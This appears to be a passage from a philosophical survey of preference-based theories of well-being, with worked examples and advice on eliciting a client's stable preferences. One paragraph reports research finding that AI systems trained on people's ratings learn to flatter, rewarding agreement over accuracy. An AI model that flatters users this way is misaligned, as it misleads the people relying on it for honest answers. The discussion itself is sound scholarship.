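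Across all the scenarios, choice and predicted happiness agreed 83% of the time. In all seven scenarios where one option offered more money, that option did better on the choice question than on the happiness question. In a choice between an apple and an orange, where the researchers expected almost no conflict, only 5% of the students who saw a difference in happiness gave conflicting answers. Conflicts were most common in scenarios modelled on decisions that students had named as important in their own lives. In one of these, 35% of those who saw a difference thought that following their interests would make them happier than a practical career, but said they would choose the practical career.

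These students were not necessarily making a mistake. Benjamin and colleagues also asked them about eleven other aspects of life. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status helped predict the students' choices even after accounting for their own expected happiness. Expected happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other aspects raised this only to 41%. A recruiter should therefore ask which job would make his client happier, but he should not assume that she is confused if she prefers the other job. The choices in the study were hypothetical, and people can be wrong about what will make them happy.

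How the questions were asked affected the results. The share favouring an option differed between the two questions by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both, but by only 7.4 points when different people answered each. Some people may have assumed that two questions called for two different answers, so a recruiter who asks about happiness and choice one after the other may create part of the conflict he finds. Wording mattered too. Among the Denver patients, choices conflicted with predicted happiness 17% of the time and with predicted satisfaction with life 11% of the time.

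### Showing people their own inconsistencies

A direct way to find out whether a choice was a mistake is to show it to the person who made it. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked people to make hypothetical decisions about risk, pointed out the choices that conflicted with standard principles, and let them reconsider. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a similar experiment with real money and 110 people, most of them undergraduates.

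Participants first decided which of several rules they wanted their choices to follow. One was transitivity, introduced in the first section. Another was that someone who picks black from black, grey and white should still pick black when white is not available. Accepting a rule meant that it would determine some of their choices, so participants had a reason to answer carefully. On average, about 85% accepted each standard rule. To check whether people were accepting rules just to be agreeable, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each one, such as a rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A. Only about 10% accepted these.

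The participants then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. People who had accepted a rule broke it in 30% of the relevant decisions, and people who had not accepted it broke it in 24%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Finally, the participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave things as they were. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict in place in 37%.

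In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) found good evidence that many inconsistent choices are mistakes by the person's own standards, but for fewer rules than the overall figure of 47% suggests. They reanalysed the data one rule at a time, comparing how often people changed their choices to fit a standard rule with how often they changed them to fit its opposite. The standard rule had a clear advantage in only two of the six cases, transitivity and the rule about black, grey and white. They then tested the black, grey and white rule online with 451 new participants. The main results held, though the effects were smaller.

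Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment had already provided reason for caution with a more complicated rule, which says that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery should not change which of them a person prefers. When people saw that they had broken this rule, they brought 31% of the conflicting choices into line with it. People who had accepted the opposite rule also brought 31% of their conflicting choices into line with that one. Bayle and colleagues suggest that many people may not recognise violations of the more demanding rules even when someone points them out. Whatever the reason, a prescriber should not read too much into a client's change of mind after he has shown her an inconsistency, because some people will change their answers to fit whatever principle is in front of them.

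### When to believe the words and when the behaviour

What people say after some thought can correct what they do on impulse. Kazeev and Phan (2026) rely heavily on this idea in *Position*, a workshop paper on training AI systems. They point out that people say they want AI to be accurate and honest, but tend to reward answers that agree with them when rating its responses. Systems trained on those ratings learn to flatter. Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which they describe as people's aspirations. They likewise see late-night scrolling as a series of momentary choices that companies have designed their products to encourage.

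The opposite can also happen. Imagine a man from a family of doctors who always says he wants to study medicine but has put off applying three times. He spends his evenings and most of his spare money restoring violins. His stated wish is calm and consistent, but it may be his father's. If aspirations always outranked choices, an adviser would have to treat the violin work as a weakness and help him overcome it.

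Kazeev and Phan's own examples show that people's declared values need checking too. In one survey they cite, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. In another, about 30% of adults worldwide said that bringing up a child properly requires physical punishment. Kazeev and Phan do not want AI to adopt these values, and they decide which values to exclude by using outside standards, such as whether a claim is true or a rule applies to everyone equally. Those standards may be sensible for AI, but an adviser can't use them to work out whether the man would rather be a doctor or a violin restorer, since both jobs are honest and lawful.

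The example of flattery suggests a more useful test, which is whether a choice depends on the person not noticing something. Someone who likes a flattering answer usually likes it because she thinks it is correct, and she would lose interest if she learned that it was not, so her choice is weak evidence of what she wants. The man knows exactly what he is doing with the violins. He does it repeatedly, at his own expense and against his family's wishes, so his behaviour is strong evidence that he cares about it.

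Temptation is harder, because a smoker also knows what she is doing, but the rest of her behaviour can help. According to figures that Beshears and colleagues cite, 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year while trying to. Those attempts support what the smokers said. If the man had hidden his tools to make himself finish his application, his adviser would have more reason to believe that he wanted the medical career.

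### One person with two prices

Sometimes a person's choices conflict and nobody can say which one is the mistake. Under Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's rule, introduced in the first section, an observer can still conclude that one option is better for her than another, but only if she never chooses the second when both are available.

Suppose a shopper would pay up to £8 for a large pack of minced beef labelled "25% fat", and up to £12 for the same pack labelled "75% lean". The labels mean the same thing, so we can treat the difference in wording as irrelevant to her welfare.

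| Price | Labelled "25% fat" | Labelled "75% lean" | Effect of buying |
|---:|---|---|---|
| £6 | Buys | Buys | Gain |
| £10 | Refuses | Buys | Undetermined |
| £14 | Refuses | Refuses | Loss |

At £6 she buys the beef whatever the label, so buying is better for her than keeping the money. At £14 she never buys it, so keeping the money is better. At £10 her choice depends on the label, so the rule doesn't determine which is better. Equivalently, the beef is worth between £8 and £12 to her, so she gains £2 to £6 by buying it at £6 and loses £2 to £6 by buying it at £14. At £10 she could lose or gain up to £2.

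Suppose she offered £12 only because she thought "75% lean" meant that the beef had 75% less fat than ordinary mince. Bernheim counts a choice as a mistake if the person's view of the options conflicts with the information available to them, and they would choose differently without that error. We can check this by asking her how much fat is in the pack, which has a definite answer, and then explaining the label. If she would now pay no more than £8 under either label, we can discard the £12 offer. Buying at £10 then leaves her £2 worse off.

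A drawback of the rule is that further observations can only widen the range, unless they expose a mistake. Somebody who tried ten labels might find one at which the shopper would pay only £5 and another at which she would pay £15, and the rule would then settle even less. The observer must also decide which features of the situation are irrelevant, and for some people the label may be part of what they are paying for. Beshears and colleagues mention people who prefer the taste of Pepsi in blind tests but feel good drinking Coke from a Coke bottle.

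### Whether there is a true preference to find

The economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden think that much of this talk about correcting mistakes rests on a false picture of the mind. On this picture, a rational agent inside the shopper knows what the beef is worth to her, but bad labels and faulty reasoning stop this agent from getting her way. They see "no general reason" to believe that such agents exist. A shop has to present the beef in some way, and the price she would pay may always depend on the presentation.

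Fumagalli presents the objection as a dilemma. If a person's informed preferences are attitudes she really has, psychology gives little reason to think they are consistent and well informed. If they are only the attitudes she would have in other circumstances, they may be a poor guide to what is good for her as she is. The economist Tyler Cowen, for example, has argued that a self with radically different mental capacities would be a different individual, who could not judge the original person's welfare.

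Fumagalli's main reply, described in the first section, is that the theory sets conditions on preferences and does not require any inner agent to hold them. He illustrates this with Bernheim and Rangel's rule. The range from £8 to £12 summarises what the shopper would do. It does not estimate a hidden true price, and it is compatible with her making up her mind only when she reaches the shelf. Fumagalli also thinks people are rarely so inconsistent that an observer can learn nothing, because most of their choices fit together and they are often willing to correct the ones that break transitivity. He cites Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment for this, and transitivity is one of the two rules for which their result held up in the reanalysis.

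This answers the charge that the theory needs an inner agent. It is less useful to a prescriber, who may have to advise the shopper at a price of £10. If he shows her both labels and she settles on £9, she has formed a preference by comparing them, not revealed one she already had. That preference seems a good basis for advice, provided she made the decision herself and would stand by it. Preferences endorsed on reflection are often formed this way, so how the prescriber asks for them matters a great deal.

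### How to elicit a preference she will stand by

Suppose the recruiter's client has to choose between the two jobs in the survey, one paying $80,000 with more sleep and the other $140,000 with less. The recruiter should ask her what she wants before he gives any opinion, and without presenting either job as the normal choice, ideally in private and when she isn't in a hurry. He should put the question in more than one way, for example as $60,000 more for an hour and a half less sleep, and then as an hour and a half more sleep for $60,000 less. If she gives the same answer both times, the wording probably didn't produce it.

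Next he should look at what she has done. He should give the most weight to choices she made actively, more than once and with experience of the results. If she stayed in a job for six years because she never got round to looking for another, that reveals very little about what she wants. He should also ask what she has tried to do, as well as what she managed, since someone who has tried three times to cut her hours is telling the truth about wanting more time, even if she failed.

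Then he should check that she understands the options by asking questions with definite answers, such as when she would have to leave the house and how much of the extra $60,000 would remain after tax. A leaflet is unlikely to be enough. Beshears and colleagues report that a two-page survey explaining the benefits of an employer's matching contributions did not persuade employees to join the savings plan, even though some were giving up free money.

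He should wait until he has done this before asking her about the conflict between what she says and what she has chosen. He might say: "You told me you want more time, and you've twice moved to jobs with longer hours. How do you see that?" Like the participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, she should be free to revise what she said, to regard her past choices as mistakes, to do some of both, or to leave the conflict alone. A useful question, which Benjamin and colleagues included in some of their surveys, is which option she would want herself to choose. He can also ask how she came to want the higher salary, who would be disappointed if she turned it down, and what she would give up to have it. He should then leave her alone for a few days before asking her to explain her decision in her own words. It would be better still if she could try the early shift for a week before she signs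 anything.

There are several signs that the procedure has failed. Her answer may change with the wording, or with who is in the room. She may be able to repeat the recruiter's reasons but have none of her own. She may agree with whatever he suggests. He can test this by making an equally sympathetic case for the other job on another day. If she accepts that too, he learns nothing from her agreement. If she keeps acting against her decision and doesn't see this as a lapse, she may never have endorsed it. And if client after client endorses the job he would have picked, he is probably leading them.

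When he sees these signs, he should not choose one of her answers and call it her real preference. He can tell her what remains unsettled. For instance, she seems willing to give up one hour of sleep for $60,000 but not two hours, and this job would take somewhere in between. She may be able to decide once she knows exactly what the question is.

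## Which wants count towards a person's good

Suppose the recruiter's client settles on the $140,000 job. She gives the same answer however he puts the question, she knows what the hours are, and a week later she hasn't changed her mind. She says the money will put her nephew through medical school. Her want is sincere and well informed. But the money will benefit her nephew, while the job will leave her with six hours' sleep a night, so it is fair to ask whether getting what she wants would be good for her.

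Philosophers have described many wants like this, which rest on no mistake but still seem to have little to do with the person's own good. Preference theorists usually respond by counting only wants of a certain sort, but they have struggled to find a restriction that excludes all the troublesome wants and no others.

### Events the person never hears about

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease believed to be fatal. Parfit feels sorry for the man and strongly wants him to recover. They never meet again, and the man recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If people always benefit from getting what they want, the recovery made Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends a very simple preference theory against most of the standard objections, but admits that the theory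 is probably false because of cases like this one.

The philosopher Mark Overvold proposed counting a desire only if the thing desired could happen only while the person exists. The stranger could recover whether or not Parfit was alive, so his recovery doesn't count towards Parfit's good, and neither does anything that happens after Parfit's death. But the same rule excludes a football supporter's desire for her team to win. She may hope for a victory as intently as for anything in her own life, and Heathwood finds it hard to believe that the win does her no good merely because the desire is not about her.

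Heathwood suggests a different filter, on which a person benefits from getting what she wants only if she knows she has got it. The supporter then gains from a win she knows about, and Parfit would gain if someone wrote to tell him about the stranger. But on this view a wife's affair does her husband no harm if he never discovers it and it changes nothing else he cares about, though many people think it does harm him. The novelist in the first section would also gain nothing from her readers, who live in a country she never hears from. Mark Lukas avoids these difficulties by accepting that the stranger's recovery is good for Parfit even if he never hears of it.

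The husband also differs from Parfit in having spent years on his marriage, whereas Parfit has done nothing for the stranger. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, examines a theory on which a person benefits when she knowingly achieves something she values, at least partly through her own efforts. On this theory, a man who only hopes that people will stop clearing the Brazilian rainforest gains nothing when they stop, but he gains something if he raised money that helped. This seems right for Parfit and the rainforest, but the theory again excludes the football supporter, because watching a team on television does not help it win.

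### Pointless and malicious wants

John Rawls described a talented man whose only aim in life is "to count blades of grass in various geometrically shaped areas". Some preference theorists hope that he would lose interest if he were fully informed about what else he could do. Heathwood sees no reason to think he would have to. Anyone who is sure that he would may already be assuming that grass-counting isn't worth doing, which a preference theorist is not entitled to assume. Excluding all wants without a serious purpose would go too far, since it would also exclude wanting to collect stamps or climb rocks.

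Heathwood replies that we judge lives on several scales. The grass counter achieves very little, and we might be sorry if our children turned out like him, but his life may still be going well for him. If we stopped him counting, we would probably harm him. Heathwood also says that life is going well for a terrorist who hates children, wants nothing more than to see them suffer, and succeeds. This is part of what makes the case so infuriating, and we can say it without approving of the terrorist or wishing him success.

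This reply requires a further claim about who has a reason to provide what is good for a person. If everyone always had one, we would all have some reason to help the terrorist. Heathwood therefore holds that the person himself has such a reason but that other people may not. A prescriber who agrees cannot conclude that they should get something for a client just because it would be good for the client.

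The same approach applies to taste. Heathwood imagines twins in a dentist's waiting room, one enjoying the piped music and the other enjoying a Mozart concerto through headphones. If they want and enjoy their music equally, they are equally well off for that hour. Over a lifetime the Mozart lover may do better, because piped music soon becomes boring and few people want it very much. But someone who will never be able to afford concerts may be better off with cheaper tastes. A prescriber who hopes to improve a client's taste should therefore consider how much satisfaction the change would bring the client, as well as how good the music is.

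### Parfit's addictive drug

Parfit also imagined offering someone an injection of an addictive drug. She would then wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the drug would be pleasant or painful, but going without a dose for an hour would be very painful. Parfit would keep her supplied for life, and she would otherwise spend her days as she does now.

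On a summative theory, we work out how well her life goes by adding the strengths of her satisfied desires and subtracting the strengths of her frustrated ones. Suppose the daily craving has a strength of 10 and she always satisfies it. Suppose she also wishes she were free of the drug, with a strength of 4, and never gets this wish. Her net gain is:

10 − 4 = 6 a day

6 × 365 = 2,190 a year

Yet almost nobody would accept the offer. People sometimes refuse things that would be good for them, but it is hard to say what good accepting this offer would do them.

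One answer is to count only the desires a person wants to have, as shown by her second-order desires, which are desires about her own desires. On this view, satisfying a craving she would rather not have does her no good. But animals and very young children have no second-order desires, and some adults never think about their desires, yet all of them can be well or badly off. Second-order desires can also be at fault. Raibley takes an example from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, in which a woman called Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian, is horrified, and wants never to act on her desires for women. This account would exclude those desires, although acting on them would probably make her much happier than suppressing them.

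Parfit answered by counting only global desires, which are about a person's life as a whole or a large part of it. The woman would prefer a life without the drug, so the injection is bad for her no matter how many cravings she satisfies. But some people have no global desires, and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer question whether a global desire should always prevail when it conflicts with more particular ones.

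Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, offers a third answer, which distinguishes two senses of "want". He illustrates them with a remark that Parfit imagined one friend making to another as they plan a day together: "I don't want us to do what I want us to do." In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. In the other sense, she is genuinely attracted to the thing, so that she finds it appealing and views it with some pleasure or enthusiasm. Heathwood argues that only genuine attraction matters to well-being. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man in a strange state that makes him turn on every radio he sees, though he has no interest in listening. On Heathwood's view, turning on radios does this man no good, and the drug does the woman no good if she takes it without being attracted to it.

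The table compares the answers, on the assumption that she is content with her wish to be free and that freedom genuinely appeals to her.

| Theory | Craving | Wish to be free | Effect on her |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Summative, all desires count | +10 | −4 | Gains 6 a day |
| Second-order | 0 | −4 | Loses 4 a day |
| Global | Not added up | Not added up | Worse off, because she prefers a life without the drug |
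| Genuine attraction, drug has no appeal | 0 | −4 | Loses 4 a day |
| Genuine attraction, drug appeals to her | +10 | −4 | Gains 6 a day |

Heathwood accepts the last line. He points out that ordinary addictions ruin people's health, work and relationships, while this drug has no bad effects. If she likes it, he argues, giving it to her is more like introducing her to a new food or hobby. The comparison is persuasive if she is happy with the habit, but less so if she wishes every day that she had never started, because few people feel that way about a hobby. But her wish to be free is much weaker than her attraction to the drug, and anyone who thinks that wish should decide the matter has to explain why.

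The distinction also makes sense of giving up smoking. A smoker who resists cigarettes for a month does what she most wants, in the behavioural sense, at every moment. A theory based on behavioural desires therefore seems to imply that she is having a good month. Heathwood thinks it is a bad one, because cigarettes appeal to her strongly and going without them does not. The benefit comes later, so if she died of something unrelated at the end of the month, the effort would have left her worse off.

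One objection to Heathwood's filter is that it excludes too much. Winning at chess might seem good for a perfectly cool, rational being who aims to win, even if nothing appeals to it. Heathwood thinks it seems so because we picture someone like Mr Spock from *Star Trek*, who does care about things. A being that truly didn't mind losing would be more like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and would get nothing out of winning. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that on most leading theories of desire, some AI agents built on language models have desires. They say that whether those desires would pass Heathwood's test depends on what genuine attraction is, and that one possibility is that an agent is attracted to whatever it pursues by reasoning from its basic goals.

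Genuine attraction is harder to observe than choice, so a prescriber who adopts Heathwood's view can learn less from what a client chooses and has to ask more about how she feels.

### Desires about a whole life

Many social scientists measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives overall, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. On a life-satisfaction theory, a person's well-being consists in her own judgement of how her life is going. Plant (2025) argues in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* that this is a preference theory, although philosophers have generally treated it as a rival to preference theories. *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, an earlier version of the paper, identifies it with the global desire theory. Plant reasons that a person can judge how her life is going only by comparing it with how she wants it to go, so if she is satisfied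 with her life, her global desires are satisfied too.

Plant thinks both theories are mistaken, for two reasons. The first is that if a person's own judgement settles how well her life is going, she can make it go perfectly by deciding that it is. Plant calls this automaximisation, and says he has made the decision himself as a precaution, since it takes almost no effort. Even if the judgement must be logical, well informed and free from manipulation, as a defender might require, someone could still decide that her life is perfect because Paris is the capital of France.

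The other reason is that an animal such as a dog cannot judge its life as a whole, so on a global theory nothing can be good or bad for it, not even being badly burned. Plant argues that it doesn't help to ask how the dog would judge its life if it could, because a dog with that ability would be a very different creature, and we would learn little about the original dog from its opinion.

Plant invites anyone who doubts that the two theories are the same to look for an objection that applies to only one of them. The problem about animals affects both, but automaximisation may be such an objection. A man who longs for children and has none can decide to call his life excellent, but he cannot stop longing for them just by deciding to. If so, someone can be satisfied with his life while his global desires are unsatisfied, and a prescriber should be wary of treating a high survey score as proof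 that a client has the life she wants.

### Whether self-sacrifice is possible

The recruiter's client seems to be making a sacrifice for her nephew. Overvold argued that standard preference theories make this impossible. For an act to be a sacrifice, the person must do it voluntarily, know what it involves, and act against her own best interest. But if she does it voluntarily, it is what she most wants. If she is also well informed, these theories imply that it is best for her, which contradicts the last condition. His example was a father who gives up his life so that his insurance will pay for his four sons to go to college. It would be absurd to say that this father did what was best for himself.

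A devoted parent surely benefits when her children flourish, and some people care about justice as much as others care about football. These examples count against excluding altruistic desires, as Sidgwick did when he considered only what a man desires for himself.

Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, replies that the argument works only against theories that rank lives by which one the person prefers. A summative theory instead ranks them by the total satisfaction of the desires the person would have while living each one, so the life someone most prefers may contain less satisfaction than another. If the father had lived, he would have felt guilty for a time, but he would have recovered and had decades of satisfied desires. The longer life would have been better for him, even though he prefers the shorter one.

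A critic might say that the man would prefer the longer life if he really understood how much satisfaction it contained. Heathwood answers with a story about a good Samaritan. An evil genius offers her a choice between a life of luxury while everyone else is miserable and a life of toil while everyone else flourishes. She chooses the toil, though she knows perfectly well that in the first life she would want the luxury and wouldn't mind about the others.

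The reply is harder to apply when there is no long future at stake. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night, but spends the evening helping at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. She could leave at any time, so she must want to be there more than she wants to be dancing. Suppose these desires have strengths of 8 and 6. She satisfies the first and frustrates the second:

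8 − 6 = 2

To find out whether she made a sacrifice, we have to compare this with the evening she would have had at the disco, using the desires she would have had there. Once she was dancing, she might have wanted to be there with a strength of 9 and to be at the soup kitchen with a strength of only 3:

9 − 3 = 6

So she gave up 4. If the thought of the soup kitchen would have spoiled the dancing all evening, the second total would be lower, and it would be less clear that she gave anything up.

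Heathwood's reply depends on adding up satisfactions, which caused the trouble with Parfit's drug. Parfit avoided that trouble by appealing to global desires, but the father's global desire was for the life that was worse for him. Heathwood observes that a theory that avoids one of these problems tends to face the other. He thinks a theory can avoid both by counting only wants that involve genuine attraction. Suppose you are longing for the last slice of pizza, but tell your friend you are full so that she will take it. You crave it all evening and still wouldn't change your decision. Only the pizza appealed to you, so you acted against your own interest even though you did what you most wanted in the behavioural sense. If you had been delighted to see your friend enjoy it, or would have felt guilty about taking it, giving it away might have been best for you as well.

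### Wanting to be badly off

A man who hates himself might want only to be badly off. On a preference theory, this leads to a contradiction. If he is badly off, his only desire is satisfied, so he is not badly off. If he is not badly off, his only desire is frustrated, so he is badly off.

The same thing can happen to someone with other desires. Suppose he has two frustrated desires, each with a strength of 3, and also wants his total well-being to be negative, with a strength of 10. The first two desires give a total of −6. That satisfies the third, which adds 10 and brings the total to +4. But now the third desire is frustrated, so we subtract 10 instead of adding it, and the total is −16. That satisfies the desire again, and so on.

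Most self-punishment does not create this paradox. Heathwood discusses a man who feels guilty about past crimes and takes a dull, exhausting job to make himself suffer. If his daily frustrations come to 15 and his wish to be badly off has a strength of 10, his total is −5, so he is badly off and has got what he wanted, without contradiction. Heathwood says the paradox is a problem for everyone, because a person whose only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied produces the same contradiction whatever well-being consists in.

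The philosopher Ben Bradley objects that the two desires are not alike. Wanting none of one's desires to be satisfied is plainly paradoxical, but wanting one's life to go badly seems ordinary and is paradoxical only if a preference theory is true. Raibley replies that the nature of well-being may not be obvious, so a desire about it could be paradoxical without seeming so. Bradley's objection still identifies a disadvantage for preference theories, since a hedonist can describe the self-hating man without contradiction.

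### Counting values instead of desires

The theory Raibley examines would base a person's good on her values instead of her desires. To value something, she must care about it steadily for its own sake, see this as part of who she is, and take it to justify what she does. An urge to knock down icicles or a craving she regards as alien doesn't count as a value. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) similarly distinguishes the central concerns that make up a person's identity from more peripheral ones.

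Raibley identifies several difficulties with this filter. It implies that someone who sees a stall of good apples, fancies one and eats it gets no benefit, because she doesn't value apples. A woman with severe anorexia may value staying dangerously thin, and the theory implies that each missed meal is directly good for her to some extent, even if it is bad for her overall. Raibley also borrows the philosopher Daniel Haybron's example of Claudia, a lawyer who prefers wealth and status to happiness. She is rich and respected, but also anxious, short-tempered and mildly depressed. She has no regrets, has made no mistake about the facts and is living by her values, but it is hard to believe that she is doing especially well.

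Raibley therefore revises the theory so that a person's well-being also depends on whatever makes her stably able to pursue her values, including health, happiness and good judgement. This explains what is wrong with the lives of Claudia and the woman with anorexia. It also lets the apple count for a little, provided that eating it doesn't interfere with anything more important. But health is then directly good for the woman with anorexia whether or not she wants it. Raibley acknowledges that this is a different theory from the one he started with, and it is no longer purely a preference account.

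### A test for a doubtful want

Philosophers haven't agreed on a filter, but the recruiter can still find out whether what his client wants really appeals to her. He might ask how she would feel if her nephew won a scholarship that covered all his fees. If she would mainly be relieved that she no longer had to take the job, she probably sees paying as a duty. If she would be a little disappointed because she had looked forward to helping him become a doctor, she wants to help him for her own sake too.

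More generally, a prescriber can ask whether the client would be glad to have the thing if nobody expected it of her or would ever praise or blame her for it. He should check her answer against how she felt when she got something similar before. If Claudia says another promotion would delight her, he could ask how long she enjoyed the last one.

The prescriber can then ask whether the client would be sorry to lose the want itself. The grass counter would be sorry, so the prescriber has no good reason to tell him that counting does him no good, however strange it seems. The woman who takes the drug would be glad to be rid of her craving. If a client wants to be rid of a desire, the prescriber should also ask why. The woman would say that she gets nothing out of the drug, whereas Lynn would say that she is frightened or ashamed, which doesn't show that acting on her desires would be bad for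 her.

A want that passes this test can still be a bad one to satisfy. Cigarettes have real appeal for a smoker, so each one does her some good, but they may frustrate many of her other desires later. Some wants that fail the test still deserve the prescriber's help, because people are free to make sacrifices for others. If the client is paying for the nephew's degree out of duty, the recruiter should not count it as a benefit to her when he weighs the job against her lost sleep. He could then ask how much the fees are, since a job at $110,000 with better hours might cover them.

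## What a person would want with better information

The recruiter's client has told him what she wants, and he knows which parts of it appeal to her, but neither of them knows what several years on six hours' sleep a night would do to her. If she knew, she might want a different job, so it seems sensible to ask what she would want with better information. Philosophers call this idealisation, and the informed and ideal versions of the theory in the first section both rely on it. But nobody can ask a better-informed version of her, and philosophers disagree about how much that version should know and whether her advice would suit the actual client. They also disagree about why anyone should correct wants at all, if wants are what make things good.

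### From a forecast to a complete education

Sidgwick noticed that people are often disappointed when they get what they most want. It turns out to be "mere dust and ashes in the eating", a phrase of his that Heathwood quotes. His remedy was the perfect forecast described in the first section. The forecast has to be emotional as well as intellectual, because someone can know a fact without its affecting what she wants. The client knows that tired people are irritable, but she might think differently about the job if she could briefly feel what she would be like with her nephew after a week of early shifts.

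Rawls applied the idea to whole plans of life. A woman might correctly predict that she would love running a restaurant and that she would love having small children, without noticing that she would have to do both at six in the evening. If she compares whole plans, she will see the conflict.

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed that a person repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they could affect what she wants. He called this cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. The method uses only facts, without preaching or praise. For example, a man who was bitten by a dog when he was four might still avoid dogs, even though he knows that most are harmless. If he pictured the facts clearly every time he met a dog, the aversion might fade, and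 Brandt would then call it irrational.

Facts can also remove wants that have nothing wrong with them. The philosopher Allan Gibbard raised the case of someone who would lose the wish to eat in company if he vividly pictured what was going on inside the other diners' bodies. Losing that wish would not show that he should eat alone.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains how theories of this kind come to demand more and more. A person needs facts about the thing she wants and about the alternatives, and enough intelligence to understand them. To choose between two films, she would also have to know how each would affect her, and only a person who has seen both knows that. Applied to whole lives, this requires an informed self who has experienced every life open to the person, and who may have little in common with her. Shemmer imagines a labourer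 with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and discovered the joy of proving difficult theorems. The informed self would love to tackle a hard problem, but we learn very little from that about what would be good for the labourer.

The philosopher James Griffin made the same point with caviar, which he had not learned to like. He accepted that he would want different things if he fully appreciated what everything was like. Still, he wrote, "you would do me no favour by giving me caviar now", unless it was part of training his palate. If what is good for people is whatever their informed selves would want for themselves, giving him caviar now would be good for him anyway.

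### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asked instead what a fully informed person would want his actual, less informed self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, and milk is familiar. He is also dehydrated but can't tell this from how he feels. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and worsen his dehydration.

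Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind, history and surroundings, and who makes no mistakes about means and ends. Lonnie-Plus knows that drinking plenty of clear fluids would soon make Lonnie feel better and even ease his homesickness, but also how distasteful Lonnie would find them. Weighing all this, he would want to drink clear fluids if he were in Lonnie's place. Railton concludes that clear fluids are good for Lonnie, whatever Lonnie craves.

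The new question also works for the caviar example. Griffin's informed self might want caviar for himself but want the actual Griffin to have something he already likes, or to try a little cheap roe on toast first to see whether he likes it.

Railton thinks his account helps to explain how well people fare. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear fluids. Tad drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie drinks his milk and stays listless. Both men get what they want, but only Tad wants what is in his interest. Tad would recover just as well if he chose the fluids by luck, and Lonnie would feel no better if he were convinced that milk was the right choice.

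According to Railton, the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes and the available drinks, not because Lonnie-Plus wants them. Lonnie-Plus is responding to those facts. Railton compares him to someone who knows all the relevant physics and puts the chance of a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium at one in five. She does so because that is the chance, and her judgement has no effect on the uranium. This makes Lonnie-Plus less mysterious, since in principle we could study the facts directly and leave him out. But his reactions still matter, because there are countless facts about Lonnie, and Railton picks out the ones that bear on Lonnie's good by asking which of them would sway Lonnie-Plus.

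Someone who imagines being in another person's place may mistake a difference between them for a loss. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) discusses a man whose strongest desire is never to become less intelligent than he has been. He would rather die. His mind is as good as ever, so he has no reason to want to die now. But his informed self is vastly more intelligent, and to him, being in the man's condition would be exactly the decline he dreads. He would want to die if he were in that condition, so the theory would absurdly imply that death is good for the man. One repair is to have the informed self suppose that he is, and always has been, in the man's condition. A doctor may make the same mistake if she imagines using a wheelchair and pictures losing her own ability to walk, when her patient has used one since childhood and has lost nothing.

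### One adviser and many lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable because no single adviser could know what all the lives open to a person are like. Much of what matters about a life is how it feels to the person living it, and a description may not convey that to someone who has never lived anything like it.

If the adviser lived the lives one after another and remembered them all, earlier lives would change her experience of later ones. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, recalls his example of first kisses. After many kisses, the adviser can no longer find out what another would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone. Similarly, a farmer who has never left his valley may love it partly because he has nothing to compare it with. An adviser who arrives after forty lives in cities will not experience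 it as he does.

Wiping the adviser's memory before each life solves that problem, because she then experiences each life as the person would. But she has to recover all the memories at the end to compare the lives. As the farmer, she loved the valley and thought cities wicked, while as an actress she would have been bored in the valley. She needs an outlook of her own to judge between them, and it is unclear where she would get one. It is also unclear whether anyone who suddenly remembered a thousand lives would be in a fit state to give advice.

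The philosopher Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in 1995. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains it by comparing the choice of a life with the choice of an ice cream. Eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, so she can go on to try the peach. But someone who decides whether to spend her life attending closely to other people's feelings or stubbornly ignoring them is also deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change so much between them that she would have no settled personality with which to prefer either.

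Two other philosophers raised problems with the information itself. David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that a fact can be presented vividly in more than one way. The recruiter's client could learn about early shifts from a table of accident figures, from a film, or from a friend who fell asleep at the wheel. All three could be accurate and still affect her wants differently. Don Loeb pointed out in 1995 that learning everything relevant could take lifetimes. If we limit the adviser to the science of the person's own day, what is good for her will depend on when she lives.

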